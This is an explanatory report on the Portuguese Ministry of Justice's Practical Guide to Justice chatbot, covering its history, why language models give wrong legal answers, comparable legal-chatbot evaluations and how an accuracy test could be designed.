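# Portugal's Practical Guide to Justice chatbot and its reported wrong answers

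## What the Ministry of Justice built and what it promised

The Practical Guide to Justice (Guia Prático da Justiça, or GPJ) is a chatbot on the website of Portugal's Ministry of Justice. People type questions about marriage, divorce and other legal matters, and a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, replies in everyday Portuguese or English. The ministry opened the GPJ in 2023 as a beta, or test, version, and users and journalists reportedly made fun of some of its answers.

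The *Practical Guide to Justice*, the project's page on the Portuguese Ministry of Justice's innovation site, describes the problem behind the project as citizens and businesses struggling to work out which justice service suits their situation. The *Justice Practical Guide* (2026), an entry in the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts the number of services on the ministry's portal at about 190. A couple who want to separate might need a registry office, a court, a family mediator or a lawyer, and may travel to the wrong counter before they find out which.

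Genesis.Studio built the chatbot with Microsoft's support, using GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, according to the Portuguese Ministry of Justice's *Justice Practical Guide*, the page where the public uses the chatbot. The GPJ accessed the model through Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft cloud service that lets organisations run OpenAI's models inside their own products. The project page's phrase "development of an advanced language model" is loose, because OpenAI had already made the model for general use and Genesis.Studio built the service around it. *Digitalising Justice* (Dias, Henriques and colleagues, 2025), a background study for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, names the Directorate-General for Justice Policy (DGPJ), a body within the ministry, as the project's coordinator.

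The Portuguese Ministry of Justice's project page limited the first version of the chatbot to marriage and divorce. It would be trained on information the justice bodies had already made available, and its objective was to pass on that information in a natural conversation, not "to create information". By March 2024 the ministry was claiming more. *Balanço da Ação Governativa Justiça 2022-2024*, the ministry's review of its work under the outgoing government, said that the answers were always based on internal information from the justice websites, and that the GPJ aimed to give complete and precise information in simple language. The review counted more than 42,000 answers so far.

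### When it opened

The GPJ's launch date is uncertain. Dias and colleagues give February 2023 but cite no source for the month. They also say that in February 2023 the government introduced its GovTech strategy, the programme for new technology in the justice system that includes the GPJ, so they may have confused the announcement with the chatbot's launch. The ministry's project page offers some support for this, because it describes the first version in the future tense, as if the chatbot were not yet available. But the page is undated, so this is weak evidence.

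The evidence is firmer for the latest date the GPJ could have opened, 26 May 2023. On that day a different chatbot opened on ePortugal, the state's general portal for public services (gov.pt, *Assistente virtual com Inteligência Artificial vai apoiar os cidadãos no ePortugal*, 2023). TeK (2023), a Portuguese technology news site, called it the second experiment with large language models in the country's public services and compared it with the first, the GPJ. This order fits the ministry's 2024 review, which describes the GPJ as covering a new subject, how to set up a company, "since June". The version for marriage and divorce must therefore have come earlier.

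The GPJ therefore most likely opened to the public between February and 26 May 2023, but the sources do not give an exact date. Some accounts place the launch at the end of 2023. That cannot have been the first opening, but they may refer to a later version, since the GPJ eventually moved to a newer model, GPT-4, and covered more topics. According to the OECD entry, which gives only the year, the GPJ began as a "static guidance tool" and became a conversational assistant over time. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's plan for a natural conversation or with TeK's description from May 2023.

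### How a language model answers a legal question

GPT-3.5 on its own does not look anything up. OpenAI adjusted billions of numbers inside the model until it became good at guessing the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text, and then trained it further on examples and human ratings of helpful answers. The result is a function: text goes in, and a probability for every possible next token comes out. To answer a question, the software feeds the question in, picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text in again. It stops when the model produces a token that marks the end. For a question *q* and an answer made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

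P(answer | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

No term in that product measures whether the answer is true. True sentences often get higher probabilities than false ones because the training text contains many true statements, which is why such models are useful. But this link is weak, and it gets weaker as the facts become more local and more recent.

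Suppose someone asks GPT-3.5 whether a couple in Portugal who agree to divorce can do so by video call. According to the Portuguese Ministry of Justice's 2024 review, they can, through a remote-service platform that opened in October 2022. OpenAI's training text for GPT-3.5 ended in 2021, so it contained nothing about the platform. It did contain a great deal about divorce, much of it from Brazil, which shares Portugal's language but not its law. The model will still produce an answer. It might say that the couple must appear in person, or it might confidently say yes and then describe the wrong procedure. A fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the sources is usually called a hallucination, and readers cannot recognize one by its tone.

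Developers can tie a model more closely to chosen documents. One method is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on official texts, or on sample questions and answers drawn from them. This adjusts the model's internal numbers so that similar text becomes more probable, but it doesn't give the model documents to consult when it answers. Fine-tuning is good for teaching vocabulary and style. It is less dependable for single facts such as a fee or a deadline, and developers have to repeat it when the law changes.

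Instructions take less work. Before the user's question, the software inserts text that the user never sees, telling the model to keep to a topic such as marriage and divorce and to say when it has no answer. The model continues from this text as it would from any other, so the instructions make compliant answers much more likely but don't guarantee them.

Retrieval gives the model relevant text to use in its answer. The developer splits the official pages into passages and puts them in a searchable index, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. For the couple above, that input would now include a passage about the videoconference platform, making the correct answer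 far more likely. The search may still return the page on contested divorce or an outdated page, and the model may omit a condition from a good passage or fill a gap in it with something from its general training.

The public record does not make clear which of these methods Genesis.Studio used. The ministry uses the word "trained" on the project page and in the 2024 review, which strictly means fine-tuning. There is reason to doubt that it meant this, because OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the main commercial version of the model, to customers only in August 2023, when the GPJ had been answering questions for months. People also use "train" loosely for loading documents into a chatbot. The ministry's claim that answers always rest on the justice websites sounds more like retrieval. The ePortugal assistant, which also ran on GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's cloud, certainly used retrieval.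 TeK describes a Microsoft search service that searched a knowledge base, a chosen set of documents, about the state's digital login and an archive of citizens' frequent questions. But other contractors built that assistant, so it is only a reasonable guess that the first GPJ used retrieval too.

The OECD entry mentions a "curated legal knowledge base" and justice experts who validate the responses. But it dates from July 2026 and describes a system running on GPT-4, so it cannot show that the 2023 version had either. Almost every product of this kind has instructions, but the GPJ's public page does not reproduce any.

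Whatever the mix was, a program of this kind cannot guarantee that it will create no information. A search engine could, because it shows passages that officials wrote, and so could an older chatbot that picks from approved replies. GPT-3.5 writes new sentences each time, which the ministry wanted because the chatbot was meant to turn legal text into plain conversation. But rewriting a rule can introduce new information, even when it only removes words. For example, the statement that spouses can divorce by video call if both consent becomes false if the consent condition is left out.

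Small risks of error also add up over a long answer. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being supported by the official sources. The chance that all ten are supported is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Across 42,000 answers of that length, roughly 4,000 would contain at least one unsupported statement. The 99 per cent figure is invented, but the example gives an idea of how reliable a model has to be before a ministry can safely promise "complete and precise" answers.

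Developers of these systems knew about the trade-off in 2023. Nuno Brás of DareData Engineering, one of the companies behind the ePortugal assistant, told TeK that developers had to limit the tool enough to keep it off unplanned topics, but not so much that it couldn't answer questions. His team was monitoring conversations to see whether it needed to tighten the limits. Genesis.Studio was building on the same family of models and would have faced the same choice.

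### The notice to users

On the chatbot's page, the Portuguese Ministry of Justice tells users that the content is "strictly informative", is not advice, and in no case replaces a lawyer's or solicitor's analysis of their own case. This caution is sensible for a service on family law, but it fits poorly with the chatbot's purpose. The ministry built it to help people find the right service "for each situation", and a person whose marriage is ending will ask about that marriage. If a woman asks which office she should go to now that her husband has moved abroad, she will act on the reply much as she would on advice, even though the ministry can class it as information.

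The notice contains no warning that an answer may be false. The closest thing to one is the phrase "Beta Version" in the page's title, but a reader would need to know something about language models to take it that way.

The rest of the notice concerns privacy. Users do not have to enter personal data to use the GPJ. If they do, as questions about divorce may lead them to, the ministry stores the data with all the questions and answers for 10 days to improve the service, then deletes everything. The short limit protects people who type in more than they meant to, but it fits less well with the page's stated aim of "continuous learning", since staff have only 10 days to notice a bad answer in the logs and act on it. The limit also reduces the evidence of early answers. If the ministry followed its own rule, its record of the GPJ's answers from spring 2023 was gone by early summer, except for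 anything staff had copied, and those answers survive mainly where users and reporters saved them.

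## What users and the press reported, and how the government answered

There is little evidence for the GPJ's reported wrong answers. Web searches in Portuguese and English found no press article or user post that quotes both a question to the GPJ and a wrong reply. They also found no response to such criticism from Catarina Sarmento e Castro, the justice minister at the time. These searches can miss paywalled articles and deleted posts, and parliamentary questions and bar association statements would need a separate search. The GPJ may well have given the answers people laughed at, but without the exact questions and replies, readers cannot compare the answers with the law or tell whether the person asking wanted help or a funny reply.

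One press article from the time, TeK's report on the launch of the ePortugal assistant, mentions the GPJ. It says the main difference between the two chatbots was that the new one had a face and a voice. It quotes no GPJ answers and mentions no ridicule. A technology reporter would probably have known if the GPJ had already become a joke, and the comparison was an obvious place to mention it. The omission is only slight evidence that the mockery was not yet widespread, because the article was same-day coverage of another product. The mockery could also have come later.

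The ePortugal assistant failed on its launch day, when Manuel Dias, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Portugal, tried to demonstrate it at the official presentation in Lisbon and got no reply. He told the audience that it should answer within 5 to 10 seconds, and blamed Murphy's law. He later told TeK that the cause was middleware, the software connecting the parts of the system, and not a lack of capacity on Azure. The portal's staff temporarily removed the assistant from the home page. People could easily confuse the two government chatbots, so some of the GPJ's reputation may be due to the ePortugal assistant, though this is a guess, and failing to reply is a different fault from misstating the law.

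Wrong answers were a known problem with the ePortugal assistant too. *Virtual assistant for public services*, an entry from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, lists hallucinations among that project's challenges and says it takes a lot of training to stop the chatbot from basing answers on false or partly incorrect information. The GPJ used similar technology for a harder subject, so it very probably made such errors as well, but the entry is not evidence of any particular error by the GPJ.

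### An illustration from divorce law

None of the wrong answers in the illustration below comes from the GPJ. Suppose a woman types that her husband won't agree to a divorce and asks what she can do.

The European e-Justice Portal's *Divórcio e separação judicial*, the EU's public guide to divorce in Portugal, describes two routes. In a divorce by mutual consent, the spouses apply together at any civil registry office and do not have to give a reason. They normally have to agree on several other things as well:

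- maintenance for a spouse who needs it
- parental responsibilities, if they have minor children and no court has already settled the matter
- what happens to the family home
- what happens to any pets.

They also submit their marriage certificate, any prenuptial agreement, and either a list of their common property with its value or an agreement on how to divide it. The registrar then calls them to a meeting and can ask them to change an agreement that fails to protect one of them or a child. If they have made an agreement about minor children, the public prosecutor has 30 days to give an opinion on it.

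The other route, and the one the woman needs, is divorce without the consent of one spouse. She applies to a court and must show one of four grounds. The first is a full year's separation, with at least one spouse intending not to resume life together. The second is a change in the other spouse's mental faculties that has lasted more than a year and is serious enough to jeopardise their life together. The third is that the other spouse has been missing, without news, for at least a year. The fourth is any other fact showing that the marriage has definitively broken down, whoever is at fault. The right answer is therefore that she can seek a divorce without her husband's agreement and without proving that he did anything wrong.

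A chatbot could plainly misstate the law, for instance by telling her that both spouses must always consent to a divorce or that she must prove adultery. It could also tell her that she must first live apart from her husband for a year. That error is harder to catch because a year's separation is one of the grounds for divorce. But the answer would wrongly present it as a general requirement, since the guide gives no minimum period for the fourth ground.

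An invented procedure could look even more convincing if its details came from an official text. Portuguese law has a status called judicial separation, which ends the duty to live together but not the marriage. A year after the separation judgment becomes final, either spouse can ask a registry office to convert the separation into a divorce. The other spouse then has 15 days to object. If there is no objection, the registrar can grant the request after checking that it meets the legal conditions. A retrieval system might easily pick the passage on this procedure for the woman's question, because it also describes one spouse acting alone. The chatbot would then send her to a registry office and tell her that her husband has 15 days to object, but she could not use the procedure unless the couple were already judicially separated.

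A chatbot can copy its source correctly and still give an incomplete answer. The European e-Justice Portal includes pets in its opening description of divorce by mutual consent but leaves them out of its later list of documents. A chatbot that retrieved only the list would omit pets even when answering a couple with a dog. A tester might mark that answer right or wrong, depending on which of the two passages the tester had read.

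An absurd or off-topic reply would probably harm the woman less than any of these, because she would notice it and look elsewhere. A refusal wouldn't help her either, but she would know that she had no answer. Public mockery is therefore a poor guide to the harm a legal chatbot does, because people share obviously ridiculous answers, while a mistake about consent or deadlines looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the law.

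The purpose of the question matters too. The GPJ should refuse a request for a recipe. If it provides one, its limits are too loose, but this is little evidence of how it handles questions about divorce. A false statement of law is more serious, even in answer to a trick question, because people in distress also ask questions in odd ways.

### The government's defence

Without an official reply about any particular answer, the closest thing to a defence is the notice on the chatbot's page, *Justice Practical Guide (Beta Version)*. Officials and contractors defended a similar government project, the ePortugal assistant, at its launch. In those remarks, which were not about the GPJ, they explained the ePortugal assistant's limits.

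The notice's distinction between information and advice is a fair reply to complaints that the chatbot misjudged someone's case, but not to complaints that it got the law wrong. The GPJ cannot establish the facts of a marriage, and whether those facts amount to a definitive breakdown is a question for a lawyer and eventually a court. But the statement that every divorce needs both spouses' consent is false whatever the facts of the case. The ministry had already allowed for the chatbot's limits when it promised, on GovTech Justiça's project page, *Practical Guide to Justice (ongoing)*, to clarify matters reliably "without replacing representatives' competences", which presumably means the work of lawyers and solicitors. It therefore cannot use the same distinction to excuse false information.

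Another defence is that the chatbot is only a test version. João Dias, the president of the Administrative Modernisation Agency, which ran the ePortugal project, told TeK that developers had trained the assistant to give complete answers. He said users saw a warning that it was a beta version, and that his agency planned two months of tests. A short trial with a clear end is a reasonable way to find faults, but the GPJ's trial has been much longer. In July 2026 the OECD database entry on the GPJ still reported "early results with the beta version". After three years, users can learn very little from the "beta" label about how far to trust an answer.

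Daniel Navas of Defined.ai, another company behind the ePortugal assistant, offered a third explanation, saying that "These models are like children", always in training and in need of more data. The GPJ's page similarly gives "continuous learning" as an aim. The comparison with children is misleading because the numbers inside GPT-3.5 stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from a mistake as a child might. A wrong answer improves only if somebody notices it and changes the documents, the instructions or the model. The promised learning therefore depends on staff finding and fixing errors, and it does not help anyone who has already acted on one.

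Mário Campolargo, the secretary of state for administrative modernisation, said the test bed for the ePortugal trial was the whole of society. He also promised to evaluate the pilot's impact and argued for sharing the results. At that point the assistant answered questions only about the state's digital login. A wrong answer about divorce can do much more harm than one about the login, which might waste someone's afternoon.

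There is a reasonable case for relying on a notice. The GPJ is free and always available, and someone who doesn't use it may turn to ordinary ChatGPT or a web page about Brazilian law. In a divorce by mutual consent, if the chatbot leaves out the agreement on the family home, the registrar should catch the omission later, and the couple would lose some time.

The woman whose husband refuses may give up if the chatbot tells her that she needs his consent, and then no registrar or judge will have the chance to correct her. The notice points to lawyers and solicitors, but many people use a free state service because they cannot easily pay for a lawyer. She also has good reason to believe an answer from the Ministry of Justice. A general notice is not enough for questions like hers because it gives her no way to tell which answers to doubt. A link under each answer to its official source would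 help more, although the passage on judicial separation would still have misled her unless she read it closely.

### What spot tests can and cannot show

Any screenshots from 2023 that turn up would record spot tests, each a few questions with no fixed sample or scoring rule. One authentic screenshot of a false statement about divorce would prove that the GPJ could make that error. It would also count against the ministry's claim that answers always rested on information from the justice websites, unless those websites contained the same error.

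It would not show how often the GPJ made mistakes. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing at least one error in *n* questions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A reporter who asks 20 questions has about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one error if the chatbot is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and about a 64 per cent chance if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Finding one error is therefore compatible with very different error rates. Finding none is also weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable, because one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time will still answer all 20 questions correctly about one time in eight.

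Screenshots on social media are even harder to interpret, because people choose which ones to post. If one in a thousand of the 42,000 answers counted by March 2024 had been wrong, users would still have had about 42 bad answers to share, enough to make the chatbot look hopeless. The public might have seen much the same few posts if one in ten had been wrong.

Screenshots are also difficult to check later. The software picks among likely words, so the same question can get a different answer the next day. Staff may also have changed the instructions or the model since. A user can crop out earlier messages that pushed the chatbot towards a silly reply, and under the 10-day deletion rule the ministry would soon have had no log to compare with the screenshot.

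A fixed set of questions avoids many of these problems. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built one to test the assistant on gov.pt, a separate government chatbot that opened in January 2025. They chose passages from across the official portal and wrote a question that each one clearly answered, which gave them 125 questions. They added 12 that were plainly outside the assistant's job, such as a request for a codfish recipe, for which the right response is to tell the user so. Another nine, including one about getting a refund for a tarot consultation, sounded as if they might belong on a government website but had no answer there.

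The tarot question, which on social media would look like an attempt to embarrass the chatbot, is one of 146 in the test set and has a correct response chosen in advance. Branco and colleagues also wrote a wordier version of every question. For example, instead of asking how to report an archaeological find, the user describes going for a stroll and coming across some objects that look very old. This is closer to how people talk, and it lets the researchers see whether extra detail makes the chatbot's answers worse. The test set is still limited because nearly all its questions started from an answer on the portal, whereas people who come to a justice website with a failing marriage often don't know which rule applies to their problem or whether the website covers it.

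## What controlled tests of similar chatbots show

Nobody appears to have published an accuracy test of the GPJ. Researchers have tested other chatbots, including ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, on legal questions, but their results apply to the GPJ only by analogy. The GPJ probably had instructions and official texts that plain ChatGPT lacked, so it may have answered similar questions better.

### Six legal questions in 2023

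*ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?* reports the test closest to the GPJ's launch, run by Ryan and Hardie, two lawyers at the Open University in Britain. They took six common problems from their free legal advice clinic and worded them as someone with no legal training would. They put three to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard in May 2023, and the other three in October. Of the 24 first answers, three were right, ten were too general to be useful, six were wrong in law, and five relied on another country's law, usually American.

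One question came from a woman who had separated from her husband after his affair and wanted to end the marriage. The right answer was the no-fault divorce that England introduced in April 2022. ChatGPT 3.5, which scored 1 out of 5 for accuracy, said that divorce law varies between countries and suggested talking to the husband, but didn't explain how to apply. ChatGPT 4 first described American law, then got the English rule right when the testers asked about English law. Bing and Bard answered the same follow-up with rules from a 1973 act that the 2022 reform had replaced. Naming the country in a chatbot's instructions, as the GPJ's developer presumably did, won't prevent it from giving outdated law.

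All four chatbots scored 2 out of 5 on another question, about a father who had stopped paying child maintenance under an informal agreement. Bing told the mother to ask a court for a liability order, although according to the websites it cited, only the Child Maintenance Service can apply for one. The GPJ's answers could therefore still be wrong even if, as the ministry claimed, they always came from the justice websites.

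Over the six questions, ChatGPT 4 earned 22 of 30 points for accuracy and ChatGPT 3.5 earned 17. The points measure quality, so 17 out of 30 doesn't mean that 57 per cent of the answers were right. The four chatbots together earned 7 of 20 points on divorce and 17 of 20 on returning an online purchase. With one question per subject, this is weak evidence that family law is harder for them. Ryan and Hardie graded the answers themselves and don't describe hiding which chatbot wrote which answer.

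### Could the GPJ have mixed in Brazilian law?

If chatbots drift towards American law in English, they might drift towards Brazilian law in Portuguese. This is a plausible hypothesis, but no source documents the GPJ doing it. A short question about divorce may contain few clues to the country, and most of the Portuguese text that models learn from is Brazilian, so a chatbot may answer with a Brazilian rule. Since 2010, for example, a spouse in Brazil has been able to divorce without a waiting period or stated ground. A chatbot that gave this rule to the woman whose husband refuses would correctly tell her that she doesn't need his consent, but would leave out the ground she must prove in a Portuguese court.

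There is good evidence that similar chatbots also drift towards Brazilian Portuguese. In *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 74 everyday conversations written to give no sign of which variety of Portuguese the user spoke. They scored the replies from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European), and 18 of the models scored below 50. Telling the models to use European Portuguese helped a great deal, raising one version of Meta's Llama from 15 to 68, but models that followed the instruction weakly at first tended to slip back towards Brazilian usage as the conversation went on. *ALBA* (2026), another test of European Portuguese, also describes Brazilian influence as hard to avoid, even when the user writes in European Portuguese.

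But a model could state a Brazilian rule in perfect European Portuguese, and neither test would detect the error. GPT-3.5 doesn't seem to have known Brazilian law well either. Its Turbo version answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly in *LegalScore* (2025), a test built from exams for legal careers in Brazil, so some of its errors about Portuguese law would probably have matched no country's law.

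A chatbot's search can also bring in foreign material. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators reviewed a chatbot's answer to a question about Portuguese rules on AI in public schools. Some of its sources came from Cyprus, and some of these seem to have appeared only because they mentioned Portugal, as with a course sponsored by "Microsoft Portugal". A search limited to the justice ministry's own pages would prevent this particular mistake.

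Models answer a fair share of questions on Portuguese law correctly when the questions make clear that Portuguese law applies. For *LegalBench.PT*, Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to turn exams from the University of Lisbon's law faculty into 4,723 questions with fixed answers. GPT-4o scored 81 per cent on family law and its smaller version 73 per cent. The researchers didn't test GPT-3.5, and the scores are rough because a lawyer who checked 33 of the questions found that four had the wrong official answer. Choosing from a list is also easier than explaining to a stranger what to do next.

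### Specialised and locally run systems

The ministry's plan assumed that a chatbot tied to legal material would be more reliable than a general one. Marinho, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Na Prática, qual IA Entende o Direito?*, tested a similar idea on Brazilian law. They compared Jus IA, a specialised legal assistant, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, both running GPT-5. Each system handled 15 cases, three for each of five tasks such as explaining a legal concept, drafting a document or finding precedents. Forty-eight Brazilian legal professionals graded the 60 answers without knowing that AI had written them.

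The graders answered ten yes-or-no questions, and a single mistake anywhere in an answer was enough for a "no". The questions on correctness covered errors of law or fact, invented references, and the use of the wrong jurisdiction. Those on reliability mostly asked whether the answer cited checkable sources that supported its claims. The average scores, where 1 is best, were:

| Criterion | Jus IA | ChatGPT, free | ChatGPT Plus | Gemini |
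|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Reliability | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Jusbrasil, the company that sells Jus IA, employs four of the five authors. It also took the cases from real conversations on Jus IA, recruited and paid the graders, and chose the scoring rules. The authors disclosed these ties and published their data, and the blind grading helps guard against bias. But the rules still suited Jus IA, which searches a large database of Brazilian case law, because in several tasks an answer lost points for citing no sources. This probably explains why the general chatbots do much worse in the task-by-task results than in the overall table. Gemini's correctness averages about 0.35 across the five tasks but is 0.60 in the overall table.

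The experiment is decent evidence that specialisation helps, but the size of the advantage is doubtful. Jus IA scored well below perfect for correctness, even on its maker's own test.

The Portuguese study by Branco and colleagues is closer to the GPJ's setting, but they tested a different chatbot, the assistant on gov.pt. A large technology company runs that assistant, which searches pages on more than 2,300 public services. They wanted to know whether a smaller model on local machines could match it. Their system combined Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama adapted to Portuguese, with a search of the same pages. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for similarity to the reference answer.

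The local system scored 4.14 on the direct questions and the gov.pt assistant scored 4.02. On the wordier versions they were about level, at 3.97 and 4.01. Without the search, Gervásio 70B dropped to 3.53 on the direct questions. In the test by Ferreira and colleagues, a Gervásio model of the same size still leaned heavily towards Brazilian Portuguese when it wasn't told which variety to use. If the two models behave alike, official Portuguese pages can make up for much of what a model lacks. That would be encouraging for the GPJ if it used retrieval.

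However, a similarity score can hide a serious error, because an answer that omits one legal condition may still closely resemble the reference answer. The judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the model Gervásio 70B is based on, and it may score answers in a style like its own higher. The local system's small lead on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that it answers them better. Its clearest weakness was excessive caution: it refused 6 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

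The gov.pt assistant is also separate from the ePortugal assistant, which the Administrative Modernisation Agency (AMA) opened in May 2023. AMA's slide presentation *Virtual Assistant* reported 17,720 conversations by October 2023 and about 10 per cent more activations of the state's digital login since the launch, but gave no accuracy figure. The rise in activations may have had other causes, and high use is weak evidence that the answers were right.

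### Newer models have different faults

GPT-3.5's mistakes are a poor guide to models released in 2026. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the change with a question from someone who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer opened with a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer and could offer only general information. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer assumed that the user was in California and went straight to the likely legal effect. That assumption was visible in the answer, so a user in Porto could have corrected it.

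For the main audit, the researchers turned 65 American court cases about unlicensed legal help into test conversations. They ran each one three times, with and without a named jurisdiction, on 23 models from 2023 to 2026. Newer chatbots gave more of the advice that American courts reserve for lawyers and referred people to lawyers less often. Four attorneys then read ten conversations each. They complained mainly that the chatbots gave advice without first asking for essential facts, which worried them more than invented citations. The typical answer was too vague to use in 2023, but the greater danger in 2026 may be specific advice that doesn't fit the user's case.

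Current models can also be inconsistent about which country's law they are applying. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one format, models had to choose the correct set of three outcomes from a list. In another, they had to match each outcome to its jurisdiction. Models could do well on the first format and still fail badly on the second, and their legal citations were weaker than their answers. The study did not include Portugal or Brazil, but its matching format would suit that pair well.

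### What a fair test of the GPJ would need

A fair test would start with questions people have asked the GPJ. The ministry's 10-day storage limit leaves enough time to draw a random sample and remove personal details. Somebody outside the development team should hold the sample so staff can't adjust the chatbot to fit it. A separate set of questions should cover points where Portuguese and Brazilian law differ. Wrong answers that kept matching the Brazilian rule would be the first direct evidence for the mixing hypothesis.

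The testers should ask each question several times in fresh conversations, and record the date and the model version.

Portuguese lawyers should grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Each answer needs more than one grader, because when Canaverde and colleagues gave 33 family-law questions to pairs of Portuguese lawyers, the lawyers in a pair agreed only about 57 per cent of the time. Some questions were ambiguous, and tired lawyers misread others. The graders should therefore settle the correct answer and its legal basis before they see any replies, and a third lawyer should decide where two disagree.

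The lawyers should count harmful errors separately, because an overall accuracy score weights a mistake about opening hours the same as one about consent to divorce. For every wrong answer, they should record what would happen to someone who followed it and whether a registrar or court would be likely to catch the mistake in time. They should also keep a separate count of needless refusals.

The sample also has to be large enough to reveal rare errors. If the graders found no harmful error in *n* randomly chosen questions, the highest error rate *p* still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95 per cent level, would come from

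(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 questions, *p* is about 1 per cent. Asking each question five times would show how much the answers vary, but it wouldn't replace a wider range of questions. It would produce 1,500 answers. If two lawyers each spent five minutes reading every answer, the work would take 250 hours in total, which a justice ministry could afford.

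## What changed by 2026 and what outside reviews found

The ministry has not published a test of that kind. Most of the evidence about the GPJ after its launch is about features that officials added or planned. It shows fairly well how the chatbot grew, but very little about whether its answers improved.

### New subjects

The first addition came in June 2023, when the GPJ began to answer questions about setting up a company, in Portuguese and English. In its 2024 review, the Portuguese Ministry of Justice explained that the online information on this subject needed to be clearer. Another reason may have been Empresa 2.0, an online platform for creating companies that the state's registry institute had started in May 2023. By April 2024 the institute had built the GPJ into the platform, according to gov.pt's *Empresa 2.0 platform has new services available* (2024). The institute hoped to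 attract more foreign investors to the platform, which would also explain why the chatbot answered in English. After the integration, people could consult the chatbot partway through an application and might act on its answer within minutes.

The ministry later added online criminal records and alternative dispute resolution (ways to settle a dispute without an ordinary court, such as mediation), probably between March 2024 and May 2025. Neither appears as a GPJ subject in the ministry's March 2024 review, but Dias and colleagues list both in May 2025. A new government took office in April 2024, so most or all of this work probably happened under that government.

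In July 2026 the OECD entry on the GPJ listed the same five subjects, which suggests that the chatbot's coverage had hardly grown in 14 months. According to the entry, the chatbot also links to Google Maps and to SIGA, the system for booking appointments at justice offices. These links address the ministry's original problem, people travelling to the wrong counter, but a wrong answer can now lead someone to book an appointment at the wrong office.

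### Conflicting model names

A January 2026 copy of the ministry's English page for the chatbot, *Justice Practical Guide (Beta Version)*, still named GPT-3.5. Other sources had named GPT-4 well before then. The earliest seems to be a news feature on government chatbots that The Financial Gazette, a Zimbabwean newspaper, had published by November 2024.

| Date | Source | Model named |
|---|---|---|
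| March 2024 | Portuguese Ministry of Justice, review | "GPT" technology, no version |
| April 2024 | gov.pt | "ChatGPT technology", no version |
| By November 2024 | The Financial Gazette | GPT-4 |
| May 2025 | Dias and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| January 2026 | *Justice Practical Guide (Beta Version)* | GPT-3.5 |
| July 2026 | OECD entry | GPT-4 models, "until now" |

The most likely explanation is that the ministry changed the model in 2023 or 2024 and never updated the English page. Microsoft regularly retires old models from Azure, so the early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was probably no longer available there three years later. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory of digital projects for citizens, also names GPT-3.5 in a listing last modified in October 2026. But the listing copies its text from the ministry's page, so it is not independent evidence.

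The words "until now" in the OECD entry may mean that the ministry was planning to replace GPT-4, which was an old model by July 2026. AMALIA, an open model built for European Portuguese, is a possible replacement. Portugal launched it on 1 July 2026 and expects to bring it gradually into the state's digital services, according to the government news item *The Public Administration’s Artificial Intelligence portal, IA.gov.pt, is now online* (2026). The item doesn't mention the GPJ, so the link to AMALIA is only a guess.

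The switch to GPT-4 probably helped, since ChatGPT 4 did somewhat better than ChatGPT 3.5 on the six British legal questions. The switch also makes before-and-after comparisons harder, because a better answer today could come from the new model rather than better documents.

### Did the answers improve?

Apart from the model, the changes most likely to reduce errors are user feedback, a curated knowledge base and checks by justice experts. No source gives an error rate from before or after any of them.

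By May 2025 the GPJ could collect users' feedback on its answers. Dias and colleagues say this was meant to strengthen human learning and control, but they don't report how many people gave feedback or what staff did with it. Feedback can help staff find bad answers, but it is a poor measure of accuracy because users ask the GPJ about law they don't know.

Suppose a share *e* of the answers are wrong. Users complain about a wrong answer with probability *a* and about a correct one with probability *b*. The share of all answers that draw a complaint is then

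*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

If users can't tell wrong answers from right ones, *a* and *b* are nearly equal and the complaints contain almost no information about *e*. With invented figures of 3 per cent for *a* and 2 per cent for *b*, halving the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent would reduce complaints only from 2.1 to 2.05 per cent of answers. Over 42,000 answers, that is a drop from 882 complaints to 861, which chance alone could easily produce. Users may also complain about correct answers that are unwelcome. For example, a man who learns that his wife can divorce him without his consent may well give the chatbot a bad rating.

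The OECD entry describes the GPJ's responses as "validated by justice experts". This probably means that experts approve the documents in the knowledge base or review sample answers during testing. The ministry says the chatbot replies in real time, so experts can't be approving each answer before the user sees it.

Approving the documents keeps false or outdated law out of the source material, but the model can still drop a condition when it rewrites a passage. Reviewing sample answers would catch some of those mistakes. If the experts reviewed a fair sample and counted the answers they rejected, the ministry already has the missing error rate and could publish it.

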